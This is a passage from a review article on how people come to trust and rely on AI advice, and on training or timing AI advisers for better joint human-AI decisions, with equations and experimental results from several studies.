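Tejeda and colleagues estimated 36 values of q, one for each combination of three levels of human confidence, four levels of AI confidence and three AIs of differing accuracy, and allowed for differences between individuals. To check the method, they had another 75 people answer before seeing the advice, so that every switch was visible. The observed switching rates followed the same pattern as the inferred ones. People switched most often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more often when the AI was more accurate. This is evidence against any rule that uses only the AI's confidence or only the person's. However,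 the model treats each person's policy as fixed, although participants saw the correct answer after every image and could adjust their policy.

### Trust that rises and falls

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, let the policy change from case to case. They used a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of several states that nobody can observe directly and may move to another state after each case. It has three parts:

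$$\begin{aligned}\text{initial trust:}&\quad P(z_1\mid x_1,o)\\ \text{change in trust:}&\quad P(z_t\mid z_{t-1},x_t,e_{t-1})\\ \text{decision:}&\quad P(\text{accept}_t\mid z_t,x_t,e_{t-1})\end{aligned}$$

The person's trust state at case t is z_t, and a model with three trust states fitted best. The person's background is o, and x_t describes the case and what is at stake. The feedback from the previous case, e_{t−1}, records whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its advice.

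The data came from 245 crowd workers who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. The model predicted individual decisions better than five alternatives. One of these was a less strict version of the cost-benefit calculation, in which people judge the AI by its recent record, misperceive probabilities, and usually but not always choose the better option. This version's poorer predictions suggest that calculation alone doesn't explain reliance, though a different version might have done better.

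In the fitted model, people who had accepted a recommendation were 11.5 percentage points less likely to drop from medium to low trust if it proved right than if it proved wrong. Trust was also slightly more stable when mistakes had worse consequences. However, the researchers labelled the trust states low, medium and high according to how often people in them accepted advice, so the model can't represent someone who distrusts an AI but relies on it anyway.

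Related models describe the hidden state differently. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) tracks self-confidence alongside trust, using data from 340 participants. *When not to help* (2025) reduces the state to whether the user is currently heeding or ignoring the AI. *A race to belief* (2025) applies a drift-diffusion model to students choosing between AI and human informants. This model treats a choice as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, and separates an initial leaning toward one informant from caution and from the speed at which evidence accumulates.

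### Learning what the AI's confidence means

People may also learn to reinterpret an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, model this with two adjustable numbers:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The AI states confidence c, and the person takes its real chance of being right to be v. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers every estimate, while w is the person's sensitivity to differences in confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI at its word, as the rational threshold requires. After each case the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts:

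$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine the size of each adjustment and can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong. If a person puts the AI's chance of being right at 90% and the AI is wrong, g − v is −0.9 and baseline trust drops sharply.

In the experiment, 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, with immediate feedback. The model's predictions matched 75% of their judgments. At first, people behaved as if an AI reporting 50% confidence were right about 65% of the time. Those assigned an overconfident AI learned to trust it less than its stated confidence, and those assigned an underconfident one learned to trust it more. In the group whose AI was probably wrong when it reported high confidence, 44% failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the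 other groups. The task had no right answer to find, so participants had no useful information of their own, and the model doesn't cover how people combine the AI's confidence with their own view.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared people's learning with an ideal standard. Suppose someone begins by thinking that the AI is right with probability p₀ and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen S cases. After k successes in n further cases, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

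$$p=\frac{S\,p_0+k}{S+n}$$

A person who starts at 70% with S = 10 and sees one failure should drop to 7/11, or about 64%. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the formula required.

That average combines two very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials from 240 people and found that 67.3% of belief reports did not change after feedback. Reports that did change moved by about 95% of the ideal amount, though this figure is probably inflated because it excludes the unchanged reports. The pattern resembles Vodrahalli's split between activation and integration. A belief may have changed even when the report did not, since people may not bother to move a slider by two points.

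Biswas and colleagues also compared 18 models of how people's beliefs changed over each run of ten trials. To test their method, they simulated people who followed a known model and checked whether the method could identify it. It identified the right model 60% of the time when the simulated people never updated their beliefs, but only 4% to 16% of the time for several of the other models. A model that fits someone's behavior well may therefore describe the wrong mechanism, especially when there are few trials.

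### What a deployed system could observe

An AI in everyday use can record its recommendations and confidence, the details of each case, and usually the final decision and how long it took. Most models of reliance also need other information.

| Model | What ordinary use would supply | What someone would have to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | AI's confidence | Unaided accuracy, cost of effort, cost of mistakes |
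| Vodrahalli and colleagues | AI's advice and confidence | First answer and its confidence, personal details |
| Amin and colleagues | AI's answer | Person's own answer and confidence |
| Tejeda and colleagues | AI's confidence, final decision | Unaided answers on some cases, with confidence |
| Li and colleagues | Case details, past decisions | Prompt outcomes, personal details |
| Li and Steyvers | AI's confidence, accept or reject | Prompt outcomes |

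A hospital could ask doctors for an answer before showing the advice, which takes time, or withhold the advice on a sample of cases, which may be hard to justify if the advice helps patients. Outcomes are often slow to arrive, as with the readmission software. Surveys may add little, since Biswas and colleagues found that neither AI literacy nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted whose beliefs would stay the same. *Mix and Match* partly addresses these difficulties by modelling the population as a mixture of several types of decision-maker, instead of one average person, and inferring the types from limited records of decisions made with AI assistance.

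Reliance on chatbots is harder to model, because they give more than an answer and a confidence level. Jones and colleagues point out that an open-ended conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence, but also exposes them to rhetoric, emotional language and appeals to authority. None of the inputs in the table would capture these.

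## The case for training the AI for joint performance

A designer who can predict when people will accept advice can use that prediction to change the AI instead of trying to change how people behave. Developers normally train a model to be right as often as possible, as if it worked alone. Bansal and colleagues compare the problem to tennis, where the best singles player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner. When a person makes the final decision, the model's accuracy on cases the person settles alone doesn't improve the outcome. Supporters of joint training would give up some accuracy on those cases to get better advice on the cases where people use it.

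### Scoring the final decision

The usual training target for a classifier is log-loss, which penalizes the model whenever it gives the correct answer a low probability. In their 2021 paper, Bansal and colleagues replaced it with the expected utility of the final decision, assuming a person who follows the rational acceptance threshold. The score for one case is

$$\psi=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)\,h_y-\beta & \text{if the AI's confidence is at least } c\\ (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

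Here h_y is the probability the AI assigns to the correct answer, and c is the confidence at which the person starts to accept advice. As before, a is the person's accuracy alone, β the cost of a mistake and λ the cost of effort. For the earlier example of a doctor who never makes a mistake on her own and starts to accept advice at 75% confidence, the score is 2h_y − 1 when she accepts and 0.5 when she doesn't.

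A less accurate model can help the doctor more. Suppose two models each separate patients with a straight line and have low confidence for patients close to that line. The first model classifies groups A and B correctly, with 10 patients in each, but has low confidence for both. The doctor therefore solves all 20 cases herself and earns 10 points. The second model's line is tilted, so it classifies group A correctly with high confidence but group B incorrectly with low confidence. She accepts its advice on group A for 10 points and solves group B herself for 5. The second model makes 10 more errors, but she never uses those answers, and her total rises to 15.

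The new score is hard to train on. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, following the direction that improves the score, called the gradient. Below the threshold, the score is flat. Whether the AI is 60% or 70% sure, the doctor solves the case for 0.5 points, so the gradient is zero and training has no direction to follow. A new model with random parameters is unsure about almost everything, and in the first experiments it learned nothing. Bansal and colleagues got around this by starting from a model they had already trained in the usual way.

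### Higher expected utility, worse results

Bansal and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, with both linear models and small neural networks. They measured expected utility, which uses the AI's stated probabilities, and realized utility, which counts the points the simulated person would actually have earned. The two often moved in opposite directions. On MIMIC, a set of 21,139 hospital records used to predict which patients will die in the hospital, training a linear model the new way raised expected utility from 0.694 to 0.760 but lowered realized utility from 0.80 to 0.765. On the artificial dataset built to resemble the two-line example, both measures improved, and realized utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654 even though the model's own accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points.

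The mismatch arises because expected utility, unlike realized utility, rewards confidence. Suppose the doctor accepts 10 recommendations and 9 are right. She earns 9 points and loses 1, an average of 0.8, whatever confidence the AI stated. The expected-utility score is 0.64 if the AI honestly reported 90% confidence each time, but 0.8 if it reported 100%. Training can therefore improve the score by raising the AI's stated confidence, without changing any decisions.

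Greater confidence can also do harm, because it pushes doubtful cases over the threshold for accepting advice. The doctor would have scored a certain 0.5 points by solving these cases herself, and accepting advice on them scores higher on average only if the advice is right more than 75% of the time. The MIMIC figures fit this explanation. The retrained model was about 87.7% accurate, so a doctor who accepted all its advice would have averaged 0.754 points, close to the 0.765 she got. The new training seems to have produced a model that she would almost always follow, even on cases she should have solved herself.

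On FICO, a credit-risk dataset, the opposite happened. The retrained linear model had low confidence in its prediction for every case, so the person made every decision, for a utility of 0.5. This was slightly above the original model's expected utility of 0.487 but below its realized utility of 0.575.

The mismatch would remain even with better optimization. Bansal and colleagues reduced each dataset to its two most informative features (the artificial ones had only two) and searched the possible linear models exhaustively, and the two measures still diverged. When they searched directly for realized utility, they found models that beat the standard one on new data in four of the six datasets. Ordinary training can't find these models because realized utility changes in jumps and so provides no gradient to follow.

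No people took part in these experiments. Bansal and colleagues warn that the behavior they assume, in which a person stops deliberating whenever the AI is confident, could be dangerous in practice.

### More weight on the cases where people are unsure

Mahmood and colleagues found a method that avoids the flat score, based on their rule that people take advice only when their own confidence, C, is no higher than a threshold τ. If the designer doesn't know τ but can estimate how it varies, the best approach is ordinary training in which each case has the weight

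$$w=P(\tau\ge C)$$

This weight is the probability that the person will use the AI's answer on that case. If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 − C. A picture that people recognize with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.1, and one they recognize with 30% confidence gets 0.7.

In a randomized experiment testing the method, 130 participants each classified 18 pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, with advice from either a standard AI or one trained with the new weights.

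| | Standard AI | Reweighted AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all pictures | 73% | 67% |
| People with AI, all pictures | 68% | 75% |
| AI alone, pictures where people are less sure | 61% | 70% |
| People with AI, pictures where people are less sure | 57% | 65% |
| AI alone, pictures where people are surer | 85% | 64% |
| People with AI, pictures where people are surer | 81% | 85% |

The less accurate AI led to better decisions, as the theory predicts, and the overall difference of 7 points was highly significant. On the pictures people found easier, the reweighted AI was wrong more than a third of the time, but its users seem to have ignored most of those mistakes. This result is the best evidence for training the AI for joint performance, because the participants were free to behave differently from the theory's model of users.

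The researchers artificially limited both AIs by stopping their training early, at about 65% accuracy, close to what people achieved alone. A fully trained network would have been so accurate that people could have added little. The method gives up accuracy on easy cases, which would be unnecessary for a model that could master both easy and hard ones.

### Agreement against correction

In the threshold rule, an AI pays no price for being wrong, or for disagreeing, when people feel sure. Amin and colleagues added such a price with their probabilistic reliance model, in which people who are unsure follow the AI less often if it has contradicted them when they were sure. If d is the share of those confident cases on which the AI disagrees, the number of wrong final decisions is

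$$E=S_H+U_{AI}+(U_H-U_{AI})\,d$$

S_H is the number of errors the person makes when sure. U_H and U_AI are the numbers of errors the person and the AI would each make on cases where the person is unsure. The last term is the harm from lost trust.

The doctor in the earlier example feels sure about 60 scans in 100 and is wrong about 12 of them. On the other 40, she would make 20 errors by herself and the software would make 4. If the software is perfect on the 60, d is 0.2 and the final decisions include 12 + 4 + 16 × 0.2 = 19.2 errors. If it repeats her 12 mistakes, d is 0 and there are 16 errors. The second program gives a higher joint accuracy, 84% rather than 80.8%, even though it is right on only 84 scans and the first is right on 96. The same amount of disagreement adds more errors when the software is better at the difficult scans, since she then loses more by ignoring it.

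Amin and colleagues prove that a single model can face a steep trade-off between the two aims, which they call alignment (agreeing with people where they are sure) and complementarity (being right where they are not). Let T be the increase in the model's loss on the unsure cases for each unit of improvement in its agreement on the sure ones. Then

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_r}{2\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{D_c}{D_a}\,(-\cos\phi)$$

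D_a is the distance between the model's parameters and those of the model that agrees with people best, and D_c is the distance to the model that corrects them best. The angle φ lies between the gradients of the two losses, so −cos φ is positive when improving one makes the other worse. α is the person's accuracy when sure, and λ_r depends on how sharply the two losses curve. As the model approaches perfect agreement, D_a approaches zero, and the amount of correction lost for each further gain in agreement grows without limit if the two aims stay in conflict. This loss is also larger when people are often wrong while sure, because 2α − 1 is then small.

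The theorem covers simple models, similar to logistic regression, that use the same parameters for both kinds of case. But the scans that leave the doctor unsure differ from those she feels sure about, so a model flexible enough to tell them apart could copy her on one kind and correct her on the other with no trade-off. The theorem therefore describes a limit on small models more than a conflict inherent in giving advice, and the remedy Amin and colleagues propose is in effect a larger model.

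### Two models and a rule for choosing between them

Their remedy is an ensemble of two specialists. They train the aligned specialist to predict people's own answers, with more weight on cases where people are confident, and the complementary specialist to predict the correct answer, with more weight on the rest. For each case the person sees advice from only one of them. Ideally the system would choose according to whether the person feels sure, but it can't observe that. It uses a shortcut instead:

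$$\text{advice}=\begin{cases}\text{aligned specialist's answer} & \text{if } C_a\ge C_c\\ \text{complementary specialist's answer} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

C_a and C_c are the specialists' own confidence levels. Each specialist is expected to be most confident on the kind of case it was trained for. Amin and colleagues prove that joint accuracy under this rule is within a margin ε of what it would be if the person's confidence were known perfectly. The proof assumes that the aligned specialist is always more confident than the other when the person is sure. It also assumes that whenever the rule wrongly picks the aligned specialist, that specialist is at most ε less accurate than the other, which comes close to assuming the result.

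They evaluated the ensemble on the pictures of objects and dogs from Mahmood's experiment. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Adviser | AI alone | Simulated person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned specialist only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary specialist only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble, choosing by the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
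| Ensemble, choosing by the specialists' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% (about 6.0 percentage points) over standard training and 6% (about 4.2 points) over the single model trained for joint accuracy. Both gains come from decisions simulated with the recorded human answers, not from live use, and they describe the test as a check on whether the mechanism still works under realistic human variation.

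It is unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting to people. Because the researchers again stopped training early, the ensemble was almost 13 points more accurate by itself than the standard AI. They did not test a standard AI of equal accuracy. The simulated people were right 75.1% of the time, but would have been right 82.6% of the time if they had always followed the ensemble. In a separate simulation of college admissions, the ensemble had an even clearer advantage because it received information about which of two groups each applicant belonged to, while the single model received only grades and test scores.

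The live experiment also suggests that trust may fall more slowly than in the simulation. There, the complementary specialist improved joint accuracy over the standard AI by less than one point, because its disagreements made people ignore it when they were unsure. Mahmood's participants gained 7 points from a similar AI that often contradicted them on easy pictures. The two AIs were not identical, and 18 pictures may be too few for distrust to build up. But if people continue to trust an AI despite such disagreements, the aligned specialist adds little.

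### Earning trust by echoing the person

There is also an ethical objection to the aligned specialist, which gains trust by agreeing with what people already believe. In the example, the software would confirm the doctor's 12 wrong diagnoses, even though another model in the same system could have corrected them. She would also misjudge the software's competence, since its agreement shows only that it can predict her diagnoses. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an AI designed to agree with people may reinforce their mistakes. In their results, people who had only the aligned specialist did worse than people with no AI.

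In their model, though, people who feel sure never change their minds, so the doctor would get those 12 scans wrong whatever the software recommended. Agreeing with her on them adds no errors, and the trust this earns helps her with the scans she is unsure about.

The reply fails if disagreement sometimes changes a confident person's mind. In the example, accurate software led to 19.2 errors, compared with 16 when the software echoed her. If the accurate software persuaded her to correct 4 of her 12 mistakes, the total would fall to 15.2, and accurate software would be better than echoing. Agreement may also do harm that the model leaves out, for instance if it convinces a doctor that she doesn't need the second opinion she would have asked a colleague for. But joint training doesn't require the AI to echo the person. Mahmood's reweighted AI was trained to give the correct answer on every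 picture, with less weight on the easy ones.

### Choosing which errors the AI makes

Developers can also fit an AI to its users without modelling when they rely on it, by choosing the kind of error it makes. Most detection systems have an adjustable cutoff. Lowering it catches more real cases but causes more false alarms, and overall accuracy may hardly change.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online Alzheimer's research project in which people watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. Alone, the volunteers recognized 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. Each then worked with one of three simulated assistants, each right on exactly 75% of videos. One had a high true-positive rate, so it caught nearly every stall but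 raised many false alarms. Another had a high true-negative rate, so it rarely raised a false alarm but missed many stalls.

Assistance raised average accuracy from 66% to 73%, with no significant difference between the assistants. The weakest volunteers improved with all three, while the accuracy of the best, who were already more accurate than the AI, did not change. Which errors the assistant made mattered for the 33 people in the middle.

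| Assistant | Stalled vessels it got right | Flowing vessels it got right | Middle group, alone | Middle group, with AI | Number who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% | 70% | 2 of 12 |
| High true-negative rate | 55% | 95% | 68% | 72% | 5 of 13 |
| High true-positive rate | 95% | 55% | 70% | 80% | 6 of 8 |

Only the gain from the assistant tuned for a high true-positive rate was statistically significant. Its mistakes were mostly flowing vessels that it flagged as stalled. People were good at recognizing flowing vessels, so they could often tell that it was wrong. Across all skill levels, volunteers agreed with about a third of its wrong recommendations, compared with about half of those from the assistant that missed stalls. In terms of the joint-accuracy formula, this tuning reduced the overlap between the person's errors and the AI's.

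The key group had only eight people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most volunteers could not say what kind of errors their assistant made, and 62% thought it erred equally on both kinds of vessel. Encouragingly, people may therefore benefit from well-chosen errors without learning anything about them, an advantage that teaching can't offer.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) describes a much larger test at a company where staff mark faces in videos so that software can blur them. For two to three weeks, 78 professional annotators worked without AI, with a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it was confident about, or with a "zealous" AI that also marked doubtful ones. On its own, the zealous AI had an F1 score, which combines the share of marks that are right with the share of faces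 found, of 90.9%, compared with 93.4% for the restrained AI. After the annotators corrected the marks, both groups scored about 97%, but the zealous group found more of the faces and worked faster. A 30-second video took them 0.73 hours, compared with 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 1.05 hours with none.

The difference arises because a missing face takes more work to correct than a false one. An annotator can delete a false face from a whole video with two clicks, but to add a missing one they must draw a box and adjust it over many frames. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate this effect, because Xu and colleagues also designed the zealous AI's tracking software around annotators' habits, while the restrained AI used an existing tracker built for fully automatic work.

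The choice of AI still affected annotators' work after the company took the AI away. On 12 further videos without assistance, annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were slower than both other groups and found fewer faces than those who had worked with the zealous one. Xu and colleagues suggest that people who spent weeks with an AI that missed faces came to see its standard as good enough.

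They also warn that a task in which false alarms are harder to correct could call for the opposite design. In cancer screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to confirm that an alarm was false. The right tuning also depends on the users. Stall Catchers volunteers tended to miss stalls, so an assistant that raised too many alarms suited them, but people who tend to report stalls that aren't there would probably need one that raised fewer.

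## Changing what the AI recommends and when it speaks

Developers can also leave the AI's predictions alone and change which action it recommends, or whether it gives advice. This matters most when one decision affects the next. A doctor managing a chronic illness makes a series of choices about the same patient, and she may follow some of the software's recommendations and reject others. A plan that would be best if she followed every step can be a bad one if she follows only some.

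### When a good plan is bad advice

Suppose a new treatment has two steps. Finishing both is worth 10 points, but stopping after the first leaves the patient worse off, at −20. The usual treatment is worth 2. If the doctor always followed advice, the software should clearly recommend the new treatment. But she isn't used to it, and whenever she rejects the advice at step two, she stops. Let q be the probability that she follows the advice at step two. Once she has taken step one, the plan is worth

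$$10q-20(1-q)=30q-20$$

This exceeds 2 only if q is above 22/30, or about 0.73. At q = 0.7, the new treatment is worth 1 point on average, so the software would help her more by recommending the usual one.

Her adherence at step one doesn't affect this threshold, because if she rejects the plan then, she gives the usual treatment, as she would have done anyway. If she follows advice with the same probability θ at both steps, recommending the plan is worth 2 + θ(30θ − 22) points. That is 6.5 at θ = 0.9 but −1.5 at θ = 0.5, with a minimum of about −2 near θ = 0.37. A doctor who follows this advice half the time therefore does worse than one who always ignores it.

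Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give a general model of this problem. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The policy that the person actually carries out is a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

The software recommends π_alg, the person's usual behavior is π_base, and θ is adherence, the probability that the person carries out a recommendation. To find the best advice, the software plans with the person's lapses included:

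$$v(s)=\max_a\;\theta\,Q(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,Q(s,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here v(s) is the value of being in situation s, and Q is the value of taking an action now and then continuing with the same mixture of advice and habit. Ordinary planning is the special case θ = 1.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, the plan that would be best under full adherence can leave the person worse off than their usual behavior by an arbitrarily large amount. In the two-step example, if the penalty for stopping early were 1,000 points instead of 20, even a doctor who followed 90% of recommendations would average about −82. Advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than the person's usual behavior, because the software can always recommend what they would have done anyway.

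This is a worst case, and the simulated losses were smaller. In a standard problem about when to repair a machine, ignoring adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable return if the owner's habit was never to repair. The loss fell to zero once adherence reached 0.88. With a more sensible habit, the largest loss was about 4%.

The correction is also unnecessary when decisions are independent. If a doctor sees unrelated patients, the software should recommend the best action for each, however rarely she follows the advice. This applies to most of the classification tasks in earlier sections, as long as adherence is fixed. In Amin and colleagues' model, adherence is not fixed because each disagreement can make the person less willing to follow later advice, which links otherwise unrelated cases.

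The reasons people override recommendations also matter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, which lowered profitability by 5.77%. But they also describe warehouse workers at Alibaba who fitted orders into smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for items that fold. Software that treats every override as a random lapse can't learn from these workers.

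Recommending the second-best treatment also raises a question of honesty, because the doctor may assume the software rated it highest. The software could instead show her both options and warn her what happens if she stops halfway, which might also raise her adherence. If the warning raised q from 0.6 to 0.8, the new treatment would be worth 4 points after step one and would become the better recommendation.

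### Advice with an option to stay silent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let adherence vary with the situation and the action recommended. They also let the software give no advice, in which case the person acts as they usually would. They call this option "defer", but it has little in common with learning to defer, because the person still makes every decision.

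To discourage needless advice, they subtract a penalty, β, each time the software advises:

$$r_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\cdot\mathbb{1}\{a\neq\text{silence}\}$$

Here r is the expected reward once the person has responded, and the last factor is 1 if the software advises and 0 if it stays silent. Chen and colleagues prove that if the best policy under this penalty is to advise, advising now and continuing optimally is worth at least β more than staying silent to the end. Raising β therefore removes the least valuable advice first. Their algorithm learns near-optimal policies for all values of β at once, so a user could choose how much advice to receive.

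Silence can be better than advice even without a penalty, depending on what people do when they reject the advice. Suppose a doctor would choose the right drug 80% of the time without advice and, when advised to prescribe it, follows the advice 60% of the time. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a doctor who ignores the advice falls back on her habits and often picks that drug anyway, so her chance of choosing it rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92%. In Chen and colleagues' model, rejecting the advice means choosing something else, so her chance falls to 60%.

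A more serious problem is that the software's silence can mean two very different things. Chen and colleagues point out that advice is unnecessary when the person is already doing well, and also when they are doing badly but are unlikely to listen. A doctor who took silence to mean that all was well would be wrong in the second case, where she most needs help.

The software must also learn how often a particular person follows its advice. One of the algorithms from Chen and colleagues starts by assuming the person always does, then lowers its estimate as evidence accumulates. This assumption speeds up learning in theory, but it could harm the first patients. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) found that assistance suffered most when the software greatly overestimated how often its user would accept suggestions.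 The paper's own method starts with a range of possible users and narrows it after every action. When simulated users accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, the method did about as well as an assistant given their behavior in advance. When acceptance declined over time, it saved its suggestions for critical moments. These tests used a simple navigation game with no human participants.

### Learning when to advise

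In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on people. Participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release. After each estimate, the software either showed or withheld its own, and participants who saw it could revise theirs.

Noti and Chen trained the advising policy on 6,250 earlier estimates by 250 people. The policy used the defendant's details, the person's estimate and the algorithm's estimate to predict whether the algorithm's was closer to the truth. They then compared it with four alternatives in an experiment with 1,096 participants, who each judged 50 defendants. One alternative was an "omniscient" policy, which used the known outcomes to show advice only when the algorithm's estimate was closer.

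| When participants saw advice | Right choice about whether to advise | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 | n/a |
| At random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Learned policy | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Omniscient policy | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The linear score is 1 minus the gap between the estimate and what happened. The quadratic score is 1 minus the square of that gap, which penalizes large errors more. The learned policy showed advice in only 37% of cases, yet it led to significantly better final estimates on both scores than constant advice did. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60 on the linear score and 0.80 on the quadratic score. People with selective advice scored higher than the algorithm on the linear score but lower on the quadratic score.

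People were also much more likely to adopt advice when they saw less of it. Randomly timed advice was adopted at more than twice the rate of constant advice, so better timing can't be the whole explanation. Within the random group, participants who happened to receive more advice were less likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, but caution that other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap in adoption rates.

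Constant advice seems to have made people imitate the algorithm even before they saw its estimate. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. Participants without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and these were more accurate than their average estimate. Those with constant advice almost stopped giving zeros, while those with selective advice continued to give them.

The higher scores came with a change in the kinds of errors people made. When Noti and Chen counted every estimate above 30% as "high risk", participants with selective advice wrongly labeled 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of those who later violated their terms, compared with 41.8% under constant advice. A court that cared mainly about preventing violations might therefore prefer constant advice. The participants were online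 workers, and judges may respond differently.

AI advice can also reduce people's effort, which is another reason to show it selectively. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people worked less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction, even though they gave AI predictions too little weight.

### Choosing how much help to give

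An AI can offer partial help instead of full advice or silence. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that chooses among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both. Participants chose the better of two exercise programs for a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible.

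The system uses reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that earn the most reward in each situation. The reward combines two objectives:

$$r=(1-\lambda)\,p+\lambda\,d$$

Here p is 1 if the current answer is right, and d is 1 if the person later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 trains for immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains for learning. The system distinguishes 64 situations, based on the concept, the person's knowledge, whether the AI is right, and the person's "need for cognition", a measure of how much they enjoy thinking hard. Buçinca and colleagues trained it on data from 142 people who had received the different kinds of help more or less at random.

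They then ran two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, the accuracy policy led to significantly better decisions than always giving a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with this policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second, those with a low need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

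Learning was much harder to improve. People learned no more under the learning policy than with constant recommendations, with standardized differences close to zero in the first experiment (0.06 and −0.07 for the two groups). The learning policy led to more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only for people with a low need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been part of the reason, because they gave facts about exercise but didn't show how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

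The accuracy gains came from a system that had information no real system would have. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of the AI's confidence, but in the experiments the system knew whether the AI was right. The accuracy policy used this mainly to withhold advice when the AI was wrong, whereas a real system with that knowledge could simply correct the AI's answers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later version of the paper, acknowledges that this simplification is unrealistic. The results therefore show what well-timed help could achieve, and a system that had to estimate the AI's errors would probably gain less. Even with perfect information there was room to improve, since the first group would have scored about 88% if they had followed the AI whenever it was right and matched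 their unaided accuracy on the rest.

When people had to click a button to see advice, those with a low need for cognition did so only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Giving the first group advice only on request was therefore close to giving them none.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns during use which form of support to give them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025) describes a system that narrows the set of actions a person can choose from instead of recommending one. In a wildfire-fighting game with 1,600 participants, people using this system did about 30% better than people alone and over 2% better than the AI, though the system achieves this by restricting their choice.

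### Timing advice so that people leave it on

People can also switch an adviser off. In *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026), participants could do this while an AI offered unrequested advice on every decision, on a random selection, or on a selection meant to complement their abilities. Advice that seemed irrelevant could lead people to turn the AI off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. The published abstract gives no figures. An earlier poster, *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025), describes a similar experiment in which 198 people judged moving grids with help from an assistant designed to be annoying.

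Mayer combines a model of when people switch the AI off and on with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP plans a series of actions when something important is hidden, here the person's state of mind. Before each decision, the planner compares what the person would probably do with and without advice, and accounts for how advising now would affect their willingness to keep the AI on.

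*When not to help*, by Steyvers and Mayer, sets out an earlier version in full. There the hidden quantity is engagement, e, the probability that the person heeds advice. It changes after each case:

$$e\leftarrow\begin{cases}e(1-\eta) & \text{if the person got advice but would have been right anyway}\\ e+(1-e)\,\eta & \text{if advice prevented a mistake, or the person made one}\\ e & \text{if the person got no advice and was right}\end{cases}$$

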